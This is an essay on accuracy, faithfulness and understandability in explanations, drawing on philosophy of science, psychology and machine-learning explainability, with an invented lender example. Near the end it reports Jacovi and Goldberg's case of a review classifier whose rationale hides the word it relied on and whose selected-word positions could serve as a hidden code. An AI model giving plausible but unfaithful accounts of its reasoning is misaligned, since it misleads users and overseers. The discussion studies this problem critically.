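# Understandability and accuracy as criteria for a good explanation

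## What it means for an explanation to be accurate or understandable

An explanation answers a question about why or how something happened, such as why a bridge fell or why a bank refused a loan. People judge an explanation by whether it is true and whether the person who asked can follow it and reason with it. A good explanation often meets both standards, but the truth about a complicated matter tends to be complicated, and a short answer leaves things out or gets them slightly wrong. Philosophers of science, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on this conflict. Computer scientists study it in programs that make decisions about people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists the same two demands for these programs: an explanation should make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the program behind the decision.

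The *source* is whatever produced the thing being explained, such as a person's reasoning, a program's computation or a chain of events. The *audience* is the person or group who receives the explanation.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

An explanation is *accurate* if its claims about its subject are true. Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation set the terms of the modern debate, defined an explanation as an argument that derives the event from a law of nature and the circumstances, and he required all of its premises to be true. But a true description is not always an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species correctly without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does.

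*Faithfulness* is narrower. A faithful explanation is accurate about the source, meaning how the decision or event came about. If the question is why a bridge fell, an accurate account of the cause is also faithful. Decisions are different because the person making one can be wrong about the world. Suppose a doctor in 1800 bled a feverish patient in the belief that too much blood caused fever. An explanation of the treatment that cites this belief is faithful, even though the belief is false. An accurate account of what causes fever would not explain why the doctor bled the patient.

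The same distinction applies to computer models that learn from past cases to predict new ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates an explanation of how a model works from an explanation of how the world works. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example. They trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They then measured how much each factor mattered, using two versions of a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among its contributors. The version that keeps to the model's workings gave body mass index no credit. The version that follows patterns in the data gave it some, because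 body mass index is correlated with factors the model did use. Neither answer is a mistake, but someone checking what the model did needs the first figure, while someone interested in weight and mortality may well prefer the second.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a model does not by itself explain the world, even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. For example, a program might reliably predict rain by counting umbrellas on street cameras. Saying that it counts umbrellas would faithfully explain the forecast but not what causes rain.

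### Understanding and the feeling of it

*Understandability* is how readily a given audience can grasp an explanation and reason with it, so the same explanation can be more understandable to one audience than to another. For example, the encyclopedia's entry on scientific explanation points out that a trained physicist may understand from the equations of general relativity why the sun bends starlight, while a layperson may understand nothing from them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to use it. It surveys the formulas that computer scientists have proposed for measuring complexity, nearly all of which measure the explanation's size in some way. It also notes that low complexity is often in tension with faithfulness, so making an explanation easier to understand can make it less accurate.

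According to the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, understanding a thing is the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if parts of it were different (Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*). For example, a cyclist who has grasped an explanation of the brakes can work out what would happen if the cable snapped. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and other people can check it by asking questions.

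The *sense of understanding*, by contrast, is the feeling of having understood something. Ylikoski thinks this feeling is useful because people use it to decide when to stop looking for more information, but it can mislead them. He cites experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in which participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew how various devices worked. They then wrote out the workings in detail, answered questions that experts regard as central, and read an expert's explanation, rating their original knowledge again after each step. The ratings dropped sharply, and many participants were surprised at how little they had known. Their ratings of how well they knew facts, procedures and stories dropped much less, so people seem to be overconfident about explanations in particular, not about their knowledge in general.

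Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, concludes that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it drives people's judgments of which explanations to accept. Hempel had also worried that an answer can settle a questioner's puzzlement and still be worthless as science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) offers conspiracy theories as an example of poor explanations that produce a rich feeling of insight. Asking people in a survey whether an explanation was clear or satisfying therefore measures their sense of understanding. Testing whether they understood it requires asking them about a new case.

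### A lender and three explanations

An invented example shows how these standards combine. A lender decides 100 loan applications with a formula that adds up penalty points from twelve inputs, including debt, income and missed payments. The lender refuses the 40 applicants with 50 or more points and approves the other 60. Here are three explanations of how the lender decides.

Explanation A is "the lender refuses people whose debt is above 40% of their income". Of the 40 people the lender refused, 36 have debts above that line. Of the 60 it approved, 57 have debts at or below it. So A matches the lender's decision in 36 + 57 = 93 of the 100 cases.

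Explanation B is the whole formula, with all twelve inputs and their points. It gives the right result in all 100 cases, but few applicants will work through it.

Explanation C is "the lender refuses people who live in Northside". It again matches 93 decisions, because 35 of the refused applicants live in that district and 58 of the approved ones live elsewhere. The formula doesn't use the district, but Northside residents tend to have heavier debts.

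| Explanation | Decisions matched, out of 100 | Ease for an applicant | Relation to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: debt above 40% of income | 93 | Easy | Names a factor the formula uses |
| B: the whole formula | 100 | Hard | Is the formula |
| C: lives in Northside | 93 | Easy | Names a factor the formula never uses |

Explanations A and C are equally easy to understand and match the same number of decisions. They differ only in faithfulness. If an applicant with 58 penalty points believes C and pays to move house, they will still have 58 points, whereas believing A and paying off some debt would leave them with fewer, perhaps few enough to be approved.

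Chen and colleagues tested something close to this on real loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a model to predict default and let simulated applicants improve their chances by changing features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest. Applicants who followed rankings that were true to the model lowered their predicted risk far more than those who followed rankings that were true to the data, because the latter rankings gave weight to features that were only correlated with the ones the model relied on. Rudin describes a case with more at stake, programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these programs use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could match the predictions fairly well and still be false about how the program made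 them.

American lenders could not lawfully send C. Federal rules require them to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and the official interpretation limits these to factors the lender actually considered or scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

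A is flawed too. The formula has no cutoff at 40%, and four of the refused applicants have debts below that level, so A gives them no true information about their own refusals. Rudin makes this objection to all such approximations. If an explanation agrees with the program 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and readers cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case. A and C are both *post hoc explanations*, which somebody builds after the decision by a process separate from the one that made it. Such explanations can be more or less faithful. A identifies a real input but misstates how the formula uses it, while C does not identify a real input at all.

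If an applicant's debts earn 50 points and their missed payments earn another 50, either factor alone can be enough for the lender to refuse them. The explanation "we refused you because of your debt" is then faithful in the sense that the debt was enough for a refusal, but not in the sense that the refusal depended on it. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests built on these two ideas can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think all the tests share the demand for faithfulness, but that this demand is incomplete, and exactly what an explanation claims must be decided by how it will be used. That seems right for the lender, because an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to hear about both factors.

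### What "fits the decisions" can mean

The figure of 93 in the example is A's *fit to decisions*, the share of the decisions being explained that the explanation would reproduce, whether or not it describes how they were made. Computer scientists usually call this fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as how accurately an explanation imitates the program, and reserves "accuracy" for how well a model predicts cases it has not seen. Other writers, including Subhash and colleagues, use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, which makes it easy to miss the difference between A and C.

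The phrase can also mean that an explanation fits decisions if it helps the audience make their own. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how much this reading can differ from the first with a hypothetical program that highlights the words that supposedly led to its output. The program highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the odd-looking highlights and do better at their task. Yet nobody could reproduce an output from the highlights, which have nothing to do with how the program works.

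Whether an explanation helps also depends on who is using it and what they are deciding. C is useless to the applicant who moves house, but quite valuable to a broker choosing which clients to send to this lender. By sending Northside clients elsewhere, the broker avoids 35 of the 40 refusals and loses only two approvals.

How well an explanation fits depends on which cases are counted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a program will do on related inputs, such as the same case with one detail altered. Explanations A and C fit the lender's 100 past decisions equally well. If the same applicants have new addresses, an observer using C starts to make wrong predictions, while one using A predicts as well as before. A high score on past decisions is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than a high score on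 altered cases.

### The word "plausible"

Much of the literature contrasts accuracy with *plausibility*, which ordinarily means how credible an explanation seems to its audience. The meaning of plausibility varies between fields.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing. A plausible explanation may still be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same warning about programs that explain themselves in fluent prose.

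The organisation theorist Karl Weick studied how people in organisations make sense of confusing events. His *Sensemaking in Organizations* lists being "driven by plausibility rather than accuracy" as one of the properties of this process. Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, a summary of a later paper by Weick and two co-authors, describes a plausible story as one good enough to keep acting on.

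Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues (2012) propose a "plausibility hypothesis" in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*. Under this hypothesis, a description can count as an explanation if it gives a possible way the event came about, even if things actually went another way.

Calling an explanation plausible can mean that it is possible, that it convinces its audience, or that it is good enough to act on. These senses differ when a lender refuses a loan. A clerk's typing error could cause a refusal, but an applicant with large debts may not find that explanation convincing. An explanation that wrongly blames the applicant's district may convince someone who already suspects lenders of avoiding poor districts. It is also good enough for a broker to act on, but an applicant who moves because of it wastes the cost of moving. So a claim that plausibility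 is enough, or that it is dangerous, is unclear until the reader knows which sense its author means.

### Where people disagree

On one view, an explanation is good enough if it fits the decisions and its audience understands it, regardless of how the source actually made those decisions. Someone who holds this view has no reason to prefer A to C unless the audience's purpose gives them one.

Another view is that faithfulness to the source matters most, and that ease of understanding cannot make up for its absence. This rules out C and is a reason to state what A leaves out.

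The remaining position is that some inaccuracy improves understanding. It is modelled on the *idealisation*, a deliberate falsehood that people keep because it helps, such as the frictionless plane of school physics. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes a related position on automated decisions. It calls for explanations that are sufficiently rather than perfectly accurate, and allows some loss of accuracy to make them easier to understand. On this view, A may serve an applicant better than B even though its threshold is false.

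## The case that fitting the decisions and being understood is enough

The practical case for this view comes from *expert systems*, programs of the 1970s to 1990s that applied rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, was one of the first that could explain its actions. A doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it was using.

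These answers came from a *trace*, a record of the rules the program applied on the way to its result. Such explanations are highly faithful, and engineers found them useful for finding faulty rules. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) reports that developers also learned early on that users would not accept a program that solved problems but could not explain the solutions.

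Traces were much less useful to users than to engineers. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson blamed this on the explanations being little more than lists of detailed steps. A later program for editing formal definitions, which Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen used to classify dinners in *myEACBR*, has the same fault. If a user asks why a dinner counts as a meal course, the program lists the formal statements behind the conclusion: the dinner has a drink, and the definitions allow only meal courses to have drinks. This explanation is true but helps a novice very little. Lillehaug and colleagues suspect that the designers meant such explanations for debugging.

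### Building the explanation separately

Wick and Thompson's solution was to have a second process build the explanation. The first program solves the problem and leaves behind a *line of reasoning*. The second process takes elements of that reasoning, adds its own knowledge of the subject, and looks for a route to the same conclusion. The first program need not have followed this route, called the *line of explanation*, and the connections in it only have to be plausible. Their explainer was itself an expert system that could solve the original problem. They developed the method further in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). Wick points out that if the first program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a simpler one.

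*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the method to metalworking. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a production plan lists the cuts that turn a plain cylinder into, say, a drive shaft, with the tool, speed, feed and depth for each cut. The paper's explainer, RIETO, uses the job description, the finished plan, and rules gathered from textbooks, old cases and experts, but it does not use the trace.

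Suppose a user selects the size of the cutting insert (the tip of the tool), which the plan sets at 15, and asks why. RIETO then searches its store for a rule that passes four tests:

1. The rule must be about insert size, whatever size it recommends.
2. Its conditions must hold for this job.
3. It must agree with the whole plan. For example, a rule that recommends a low speed together with a low feed cannot support the plan's low speed if the plan's feed is high.
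4. If several rules are left, RIETO prefers the one most specific to the job.

In Kühn and Birk's sample session, the winning rule was that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of size 15. The user asked why that rule was valid and received a reason, then asked for its source and received the title of a basic textbook on lathe work.

None of the tests checks whether the planning program used the rule. The third is also biased towards the plan, since it keeps only rules that support it. But if no rule passes, RIETO displays a notice that it cannot justify the value, along with any applicable rules that recommend a different one. Users can also propose their own value and see the arguments on each side, and sometimes all of them support the user's value. A separate explainer therefore has some chance of exposing a planner's bad reasoning, whereas a trace would just repeat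 it.

Kühn and Birk anticipate the objection that this deceives people, because a user who asks why the program chose a value gets a reason that the program may never have used. They accept the objection for engineers, who need to check that the program works properly. But they reply that the end user mainly needs a truthful assessment of the plan. They think the explainer misleads users if the solution with the most convincing explanation is far from the one that works best in practice. So the explanations still have to be accurate about cutting metal, but not about the program.

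This reply works well for lathes because people can check whether a plan produces a shaft of the right size at a reasonable cost without looking inside the program. It works less well for the lender with the twelve-input formula. A second program could use sound textbooks on credit risk to justify a refusal on the grounds that people with irregular incomes often fail to repay. That might be true, and might even show that the refusal was wise, but an applicant refused for missed payments would not learn what to change. The lathe user can have the same problem later. Someone who has learned the rule about size 15 may expect the next plan to follow it, but nothing guarantees that it will. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who also built explanation programs, required explanations to be faithful to the system.

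### Whether the answer is good and how the program reached it

In 2005 Frode Sørmo, Jörg Cassens and Agnar Aamodt, who worked on case-based reasoning, proposed a general scheme that separates what different users want from an explanation into five goals. In case-based reasoning, a program handles a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) restates the scheme. The lathe operator's questions below are invented.

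| Goal | What the user wants to know | What a lathe operator might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How the system reached its answer | Which rules produced this cutting speed? |
| Justification | Why the answer is good | Why does this speed suit cast iron? |
| Relevance | Why a question the system asks matters | Why does it need the production deadline? |
| Conceptualisation | What a term means | What is a chip section? |
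| Learning | How the subject works | How do people choose cutting speeds? |

Kofod-Petersen and colleagues think justification is often preferable to transparency, because showing the trace may not be enough and can even do harm. Lillehaug and colleagues associate transparency with experts and justification with everyone else. They add that an explanation the user cannot understand is pointless, even if it is true.

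The best argument for putting justification first is that a faithful account of how a program reached an answer may give no reason to believe the answer. A program can be right by luck, or wrong after following its rules perfectly. If a patient wants to know whether a drug is right, evidence about the drug and the infection is more useful than a list of the program's steps. The justification must still be true, since a false reason doesn't show that an answer is good.

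Kofod-Petersen and colleagues' own example shows what a user can miss by hearing only a justification. Their program, CREEK, recognises situations on hospital wards by comparing them with earlier ones. It matched two situations partly because they happened at 10:02 and 10:40, times it rated 95% similar. "Both happened in the middle of the morning" would be a good justification for that. But the program stored the times as the whole numbers 1002 and 1040, which are 38 apart. On the same scale, 10:59 and 11:00 are 41 apart, so the program would rate two events a minute apart as less similar than two events 38 minutes apart. The storage format did no harm to this match, but anyone relying on the program for other matches would want to know about it.

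### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers have a more general reason to let the audience decide what counts as a good explanation. If an explanation is an answer to a question, its quality depends on what the person was asking. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, gives the example of a car that crashed on a turn. The answer may be that the turn was unusually sharp if the questioner is comparing it with other turns, or that the driver was sleepy if they are comparing this trip with other trips around the same turn.

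The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this idea. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context settles which alternatives the questioner has in mind and which kinds of fact are relevant. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that explanatory power is a *pragmatic* virtue, which makes a theory useful to people with certain interests but gives no extra reason to think it true. He also points out that people routinely credit false theories with explanations, saying that Newton's theory explains the tides and that Bohr's theory of the atom explains hydrogen's spectrum, even though scientists later found phenomena that these theories could not accommodate.

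This supports the view that fit and usefulness are enough, but only up to a point, because van Fraassen sets a high standard for fit. Someone who claims to *have* an explanation needs a theory they can accept as *empirically adequate*, one that fits everything observable in its domain, including cases nobody has looked at yet. The Northside explanation of the lender's refusals falls short of this standard. Van Fraassen also keeps a role for truth. In his scheme, one fact explains another relative to a theory, so the explanation has to cite a fact even if the theory is false.

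Van Fraassen does not think fit is sufficient either. If a barometer falls exactly when a storm is coming, its fall is a perfect sign of the storm but does not explain it. He handles such cases by letting the context determine which facts are relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this allows too much. If an astrologer asks why President Kennedy died on one date and not another, and the context makes the positions of the planets relevant, a true statement about the planets could count as a good explanation. The astrologer would understand it and be satisfied. This objection is hard to answer without requiring a real connection between the planets and the death, which the audience's interests cannot supply.

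### Judging an explanation by its purpose

Leake gives the questioner's purpose even more weight. He imagines a company that went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can act on the explanation about taxes, but has no control over how companies choose managers. A shareholder whose company is in a low-tax state learns more from the one about management. Both explanations are true, so we can't use truth to choose between them. Listing every cause wouldn't help either, because a real bankruptcy depends on countless factors, including the current bankruptcy laws.

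Leake's program ACCEPTER evaluated explanations of surprising news stories according to what the user wanted to do with them. Its tests show which purposes require real causes. A reliable sign can be enough for prediction. After an awful meal, the explanation that all restaurants in New Haven are bad helps the diner predict the next meal there, even though it doesn't identify what went wrong in the kitchen. Repair requires a cause that is still at work. If a man trips on uneven steps and drops his television, the steps caused the damage, but fixing them will not fix the television, so he needs to find the fault inside it.

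How much an explanation can leave out also depends on its purpose. *Abduction, Experience, and Goals* (Leake, 1995) treats everyday explanations as chains of plausible reasoning, not proofs. "The car didn't start because of the cold" omits the state of the battery and the grade of oil, but it is enough for the owner to decide to use the garage on cold nights. This is a good argument for incomplete explanations but a weaker one for false ones, since using the garage helps only if the cold contributed to the problem.

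Plausibility is a risky substitute for truth, as one of ACCEPTER's evaluations shows. The program evaluated the hypothesis that Russia had sabotaged the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. It output the objection that Russia would not risk a confrontation with the United States. When the user replaced Russia with Libya, the program rated the explanation as more reasonable, because its stored beliefs included Libya being willing to take risks. The actual cause was a rocket booster seal that failed because cold weather had made it brittle.

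Leake allows that some goals are better served by a falsehood. In his example, from the film *Breaking Away*, a used car dies during a test drive. The salesman tells the buyer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that the car hates expensive petrol. He knows this is false, but it explains the breakdown in a way the buyer can easily follow and makes the car sound cheap to run. This explanation serves the salesman better than the truth would, but it is terrible for the buyer, who is trying to find out whether the car is any good. Anyone who judges explanations by goals therefore has to decide whose goals count. If the audience's goals count, as seems reasonable, an audience with money at stake will often need the truth.

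### The reasons people give for their own choices

Another argument for reconstructed explanations is that human experts give them too. An expert who is asked how they solved a problem often cannot remember the details. According to Wick, they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as what the textbooks recommend, and he suggests that this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good. If people accept reconstructions from a doctor or an engineer, it seems unfair to demand more from a program.

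Much of this argument's force comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position seemed to affect the shoppers' decisions. When interviewers asked for reasons, the shoppers mentioned things such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

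In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Some of them had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across the questions, such pairs roughly doubled how often students gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

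Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in these situations infer the causes of their choices from shared beliefs about what usually causes such choices, rather than observing them. People are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. To support this conclusion, Nisbett and Wilson described research in which outside observers guessed what would influence a judgement, and the guesses closely resembled the reports of the people who had made the judgement.

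Critics accepted that such mistakes happen but disputed how much they prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the theory was hard to refute, because its defenders could treat any correct report as a lucky guess. They also pointed out that some influences showed up only when the experimenters compared many people, while each participant knew only their own case. For example, if position had no effect in the stocking study, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair, but about 21 did. Position probably made the difference for some of those 21 but not necessarily all, so a shopper who denied its influence may have been correct.

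K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on when and how researchers ask for them. People who think aloud while working on a problem can often report what they are attending to. But people who are asked afterwards why they did something may need information they never attended to, so they infer an answer instead.

Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different difficulty in 2014. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had just examined when they could find no difference. Position would then have affected their choices only through the order of inspection, and judgements of quality could still have been the immediate reason. A shopper who cited the finer knit would be wrong about the stockings but might still be giving the real reason for the choice,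 like the doctor who bled the feverish patient.

The studies make it likely that people sometimes give sincere, plausible reasons that are unfaithful to how they actually decided, and that neither they nor their listeners notice. The studies don't show that people never know their own reasons. It is harder to show that people's acceptance of unfaithful reasons makes those reasons good explanations.

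One problem with that step is that listeners normally assume the reasons are faithful. A friend who is told that a shopper chose stockings for their knit would probably drop that explanation on learning that the shopper would have picked whichever pair was on the right. If people accept an explanation because they believe it is faithful, their acceptance is poor evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter. People may also accept a reason only because it gives them a sense of understanding.

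People are also less accepting of explanations when more is at stake. Few people would question a friend's reason for choosing a pair of stockings, but a court may well question a manager who says he rejected a candidate for lack of experience. If he hired several less experienced people the same month, the court has grounds to doubt his reason, even though it is understandable and fits that one decision.

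The best defence of everyday reasons is that they can influence later decisions as well as describe past ones. A manager who says he hires for experience gives other people a standard to hold him to, and he may follow it more closely because he has said it. Even if the reason did not accurately explain his first decision, it can become a good guide to later ones. This defence works for a program with a separate explainer only if its builders make the program's later decisions follow the reasons the explainer gives.

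## The case that faithfulness to the source matters most

People who rely on the reasons an explainer gives for a program's decisions will sometimes be wrong about what the program does, unless its builders tie its later decisions to those reasons. Many philosophers and computer scientists think this makes the reasons bad explanations, however clear and convincing they are. They give four main arguments: that a statement has to be true to count as an explanation, that only real causes can guide people who want to change something, that convincing falsehoods deceive people, and that people can contest a decision only if they know the reasons behind it.

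### What counts as an explanation

Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from laws and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an astronomer who derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and speed. Hempel thought such an argument helps people understand an event by showing them that, given the laws and circumstances, they should have expected it. An argument with a false premise may still be valid, but it gives nobody a good reason to expect the event, so Hempel does not count it as an explanation.

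Hempel applied the same standard to comforting stories that explain frightening events by hidden powers or God's inscrutable plans. In a passage quoted in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver 2014), he rejects them as science because nobody can test them objectively.

Requiring true premises still allows some poor explanations. In the invented lender example, 37 applicants live in Northside, and the lender refused 35 of them, or 95%. "This applicant lives in Northside, and the lender refuses nearly everyone from Northside" is therefore true, and it makes the refusal very likely. Hempel requires much the same of statistical explanations. He could reply that the Northside figure is an accident, not a law. His own example of an accident is a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Being on the board doesn't explain why any of them is bald. But he never found a general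 test that separates laws from accidents.

Salmon wanted explanations to do more than give people grounds for expecting an event. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he calls Hempel's view *epistemic* because it concerns what people have reason to believe, and his own view *ontic* because it concerns what exists. On the ontic view, an explanation shows how an event fits into the patterns of the world, which are usually causal. The two views differ on improbable events, such as a radioactive atom decaying within a particular minute when that was very unlikely. Hempel rejected any explanation that makes the event improbable, so he would have to say that physics cannot explain this decay. Salmon thinks an explanation needs to get the probability right, whether it is high or low.

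Craver develops the ontic view with the example of Jon, a neuroscience professor who tells his class that black holes inside nerve cells produce nerve impulses. The students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam. But flows of sodium and potassium across the cell membrane produce nerve impulses, so the students have only the illusion of understanding. For Craver, these flows are themselves the explanation, in the way that ice on the road explains a crash. Lectures, textbooks and equations are good explanations only if they describe such causes correctly.

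His view also excludes true statements about things that make no difference. Men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant, so a particular man on the pill will not get pregnant. The premises are true, but the pills are irrelevant, just as living in Northside is irrelevant to the lender's decision.

The difference between Jon's students and students who know about the ions remains whatever we call it, even though this can look like a dispute about a word. In everyday speech, one person explains something to another, and Craver himself notes that the German verb *erklären* contains the idea of making something clear. If causes are only facts, a good explanation might be whatever makes things clear to the audience. Craver accepts that scientists use idealisations, but he thinks that tolerating these does not oblige anyone to tolerate the black holes. That seems right, although it leaves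 open how much falsehood is too much.

A more important limit of the argument is that an explanation has to be faithful to be true only when people are asking about the source. Kühn and Birk's lathe program gave true and relevant reasons for using a cutting insert of size 15. Those reasons meet Craver's standard if the user wanted to know why 15 was a good size, and fail it only if the user wanted to know why the planning program chose 15.

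### Knowing what to change

People often ask for explanations because they want to change something. Doctors once thought emotional stress caused stomach ulcers, an explanation that was easy to understand and fitted many patients' lives. Patients who believed it tried to rest more. The discovery that a bacterium causes most ulcers led to treatment with antibiotics, which works much better. Craver says that models of real causes reveal "knobs and levers in the world" that people can use.

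Knowing the real cause also helps when conditions change. People are more likely to predict what will happen when part of a system breaks if they know how the parts work. Craver admits that someone who already knows everything a system does can always contrive a model that reproduces its behavior, whatever the real mechanism is, but people rarely have that much information.

Rudin describes a program for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of x-ray machine. A separate explainer with good medical textbooks might have justified the same predictions by pointing to marks on the lungs. Doctors would have found this convincing until the hospital bought new machines and the predictions got worse. Someone who knew about the label could have removed it from the images. Rudin had a similar experience when predicting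 failures in New York City's electrical grid. Changing the learning algorithm altered performance by at most 1%. But models the team could read helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these led to significant improvements.

However, people can often find out what to change without learning how the source works. A lender might write, "We refused your application, but if you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. It doesn't include the formula the lender's program uses, but anyone with access to the program can test the explanation by entering the lower debt. *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* argues more generally that successful explanations need to be approximately right about how one thing depends on another, and that being right about what the things are matters much less. For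 example, an electrician who imagines current as a liquid can still work out which switch controls which lamp.

This objection narrows what an explanation has to be faithful about, but doesn't remove the requirement. The lender's letter must be right about how the decision depends on debt, or the applicant will pay off $1,000 for nothing. Rudin thinks such letters are inadequate for high-stakes decisions even when they are true. The smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, and the letter does not help anyone combine the program's result with facts outside its data. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess whether defendants will be arrested again. Its score leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and some may not know they need to.

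### Convincing explanations that mislead

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes *descriptive* methods, which make an explanation as faithful as its format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Even innocent changes can make an explanation more persuasive in this sense. One of Herman's examples is a decision tree, a branching series of questions, with 40 levels. Cutting it to ten levels so that people can read it makes it more persuasive.

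Herman worries about how researchers test explanations. If they ask users which explanations they trust or understand, users tend to prefer the ones that match what they already believe. When those beliefs are wrong, a less faithful explanation can score higher. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that score well, so the field could drift towards telling people what they expect without anyone deciding to. Herman suggests producing the faithful explanation first and simplifying it as a separate step, which would let researchers control how much accuracy they give up.

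Some evidence suggests that users are easy to convince. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a study of programs that classify images, found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right. The explanations may still have been faithful, because a program can reach a wrong answer by steps that look sensible. Many explanations of image programs highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result. In an example from Rudin, the highlighting that supposedly shows why a picture would be classified as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the highlighting for why it would be classified as a flute. A user who sees only the husky version may well think that the program has understood the picture.

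Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's reasoning. The judge would probably ignore an absurd explanation but may act on a plausible one, with legal consequences for the defendant. The judge cannot check whether the explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the program well enough to judge this would not need the explanation.

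In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. They say that plausibility serves an explainer who wants to persuade, while the audience wants to understand the decision. If the program is wrong, a faithful explanation exposes an innocent mistake, but an explanation designed to convince people anyway is more like a lie.

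Their example is a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One part selects a few words from the review, and another part classifies the review using only those words. An invented review says that the film was an interesting history of Iran but that its length disappointed the reviewer. Suppose the program has learned that reviews mentioning Iran are usually negative. It has also learned to select the kinds of words people use to explain their own judgements, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The first part therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed". The user concludes that the program gave too much weight to "disappointed", although it would have classified the review as positive if it had been about Hawaii.

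This explanation is faithful by the usual definition, since "disappointed" was the only word the second part received. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the usual definition is incomplete, because an explanation must also support the conclusions that people naturally draw from it. They tested three real systems of this type and found that the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves, were usually enough to predict a system's decisions better than chance. For one system on a set of film reviews, the predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing in the systems' design prevents them from using the positions as a code, though it does not prove that they did.

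A defender of convincing explanations could reply that nobody is deceived if the explanation is labeled honestly. A lender could describe "we refuse people whose debt is above 40% of their income" as a rough summary of its decisions. Rudin herself suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A lathe operator who knows that a reason comes from a textbook has no false belief about the planning program.

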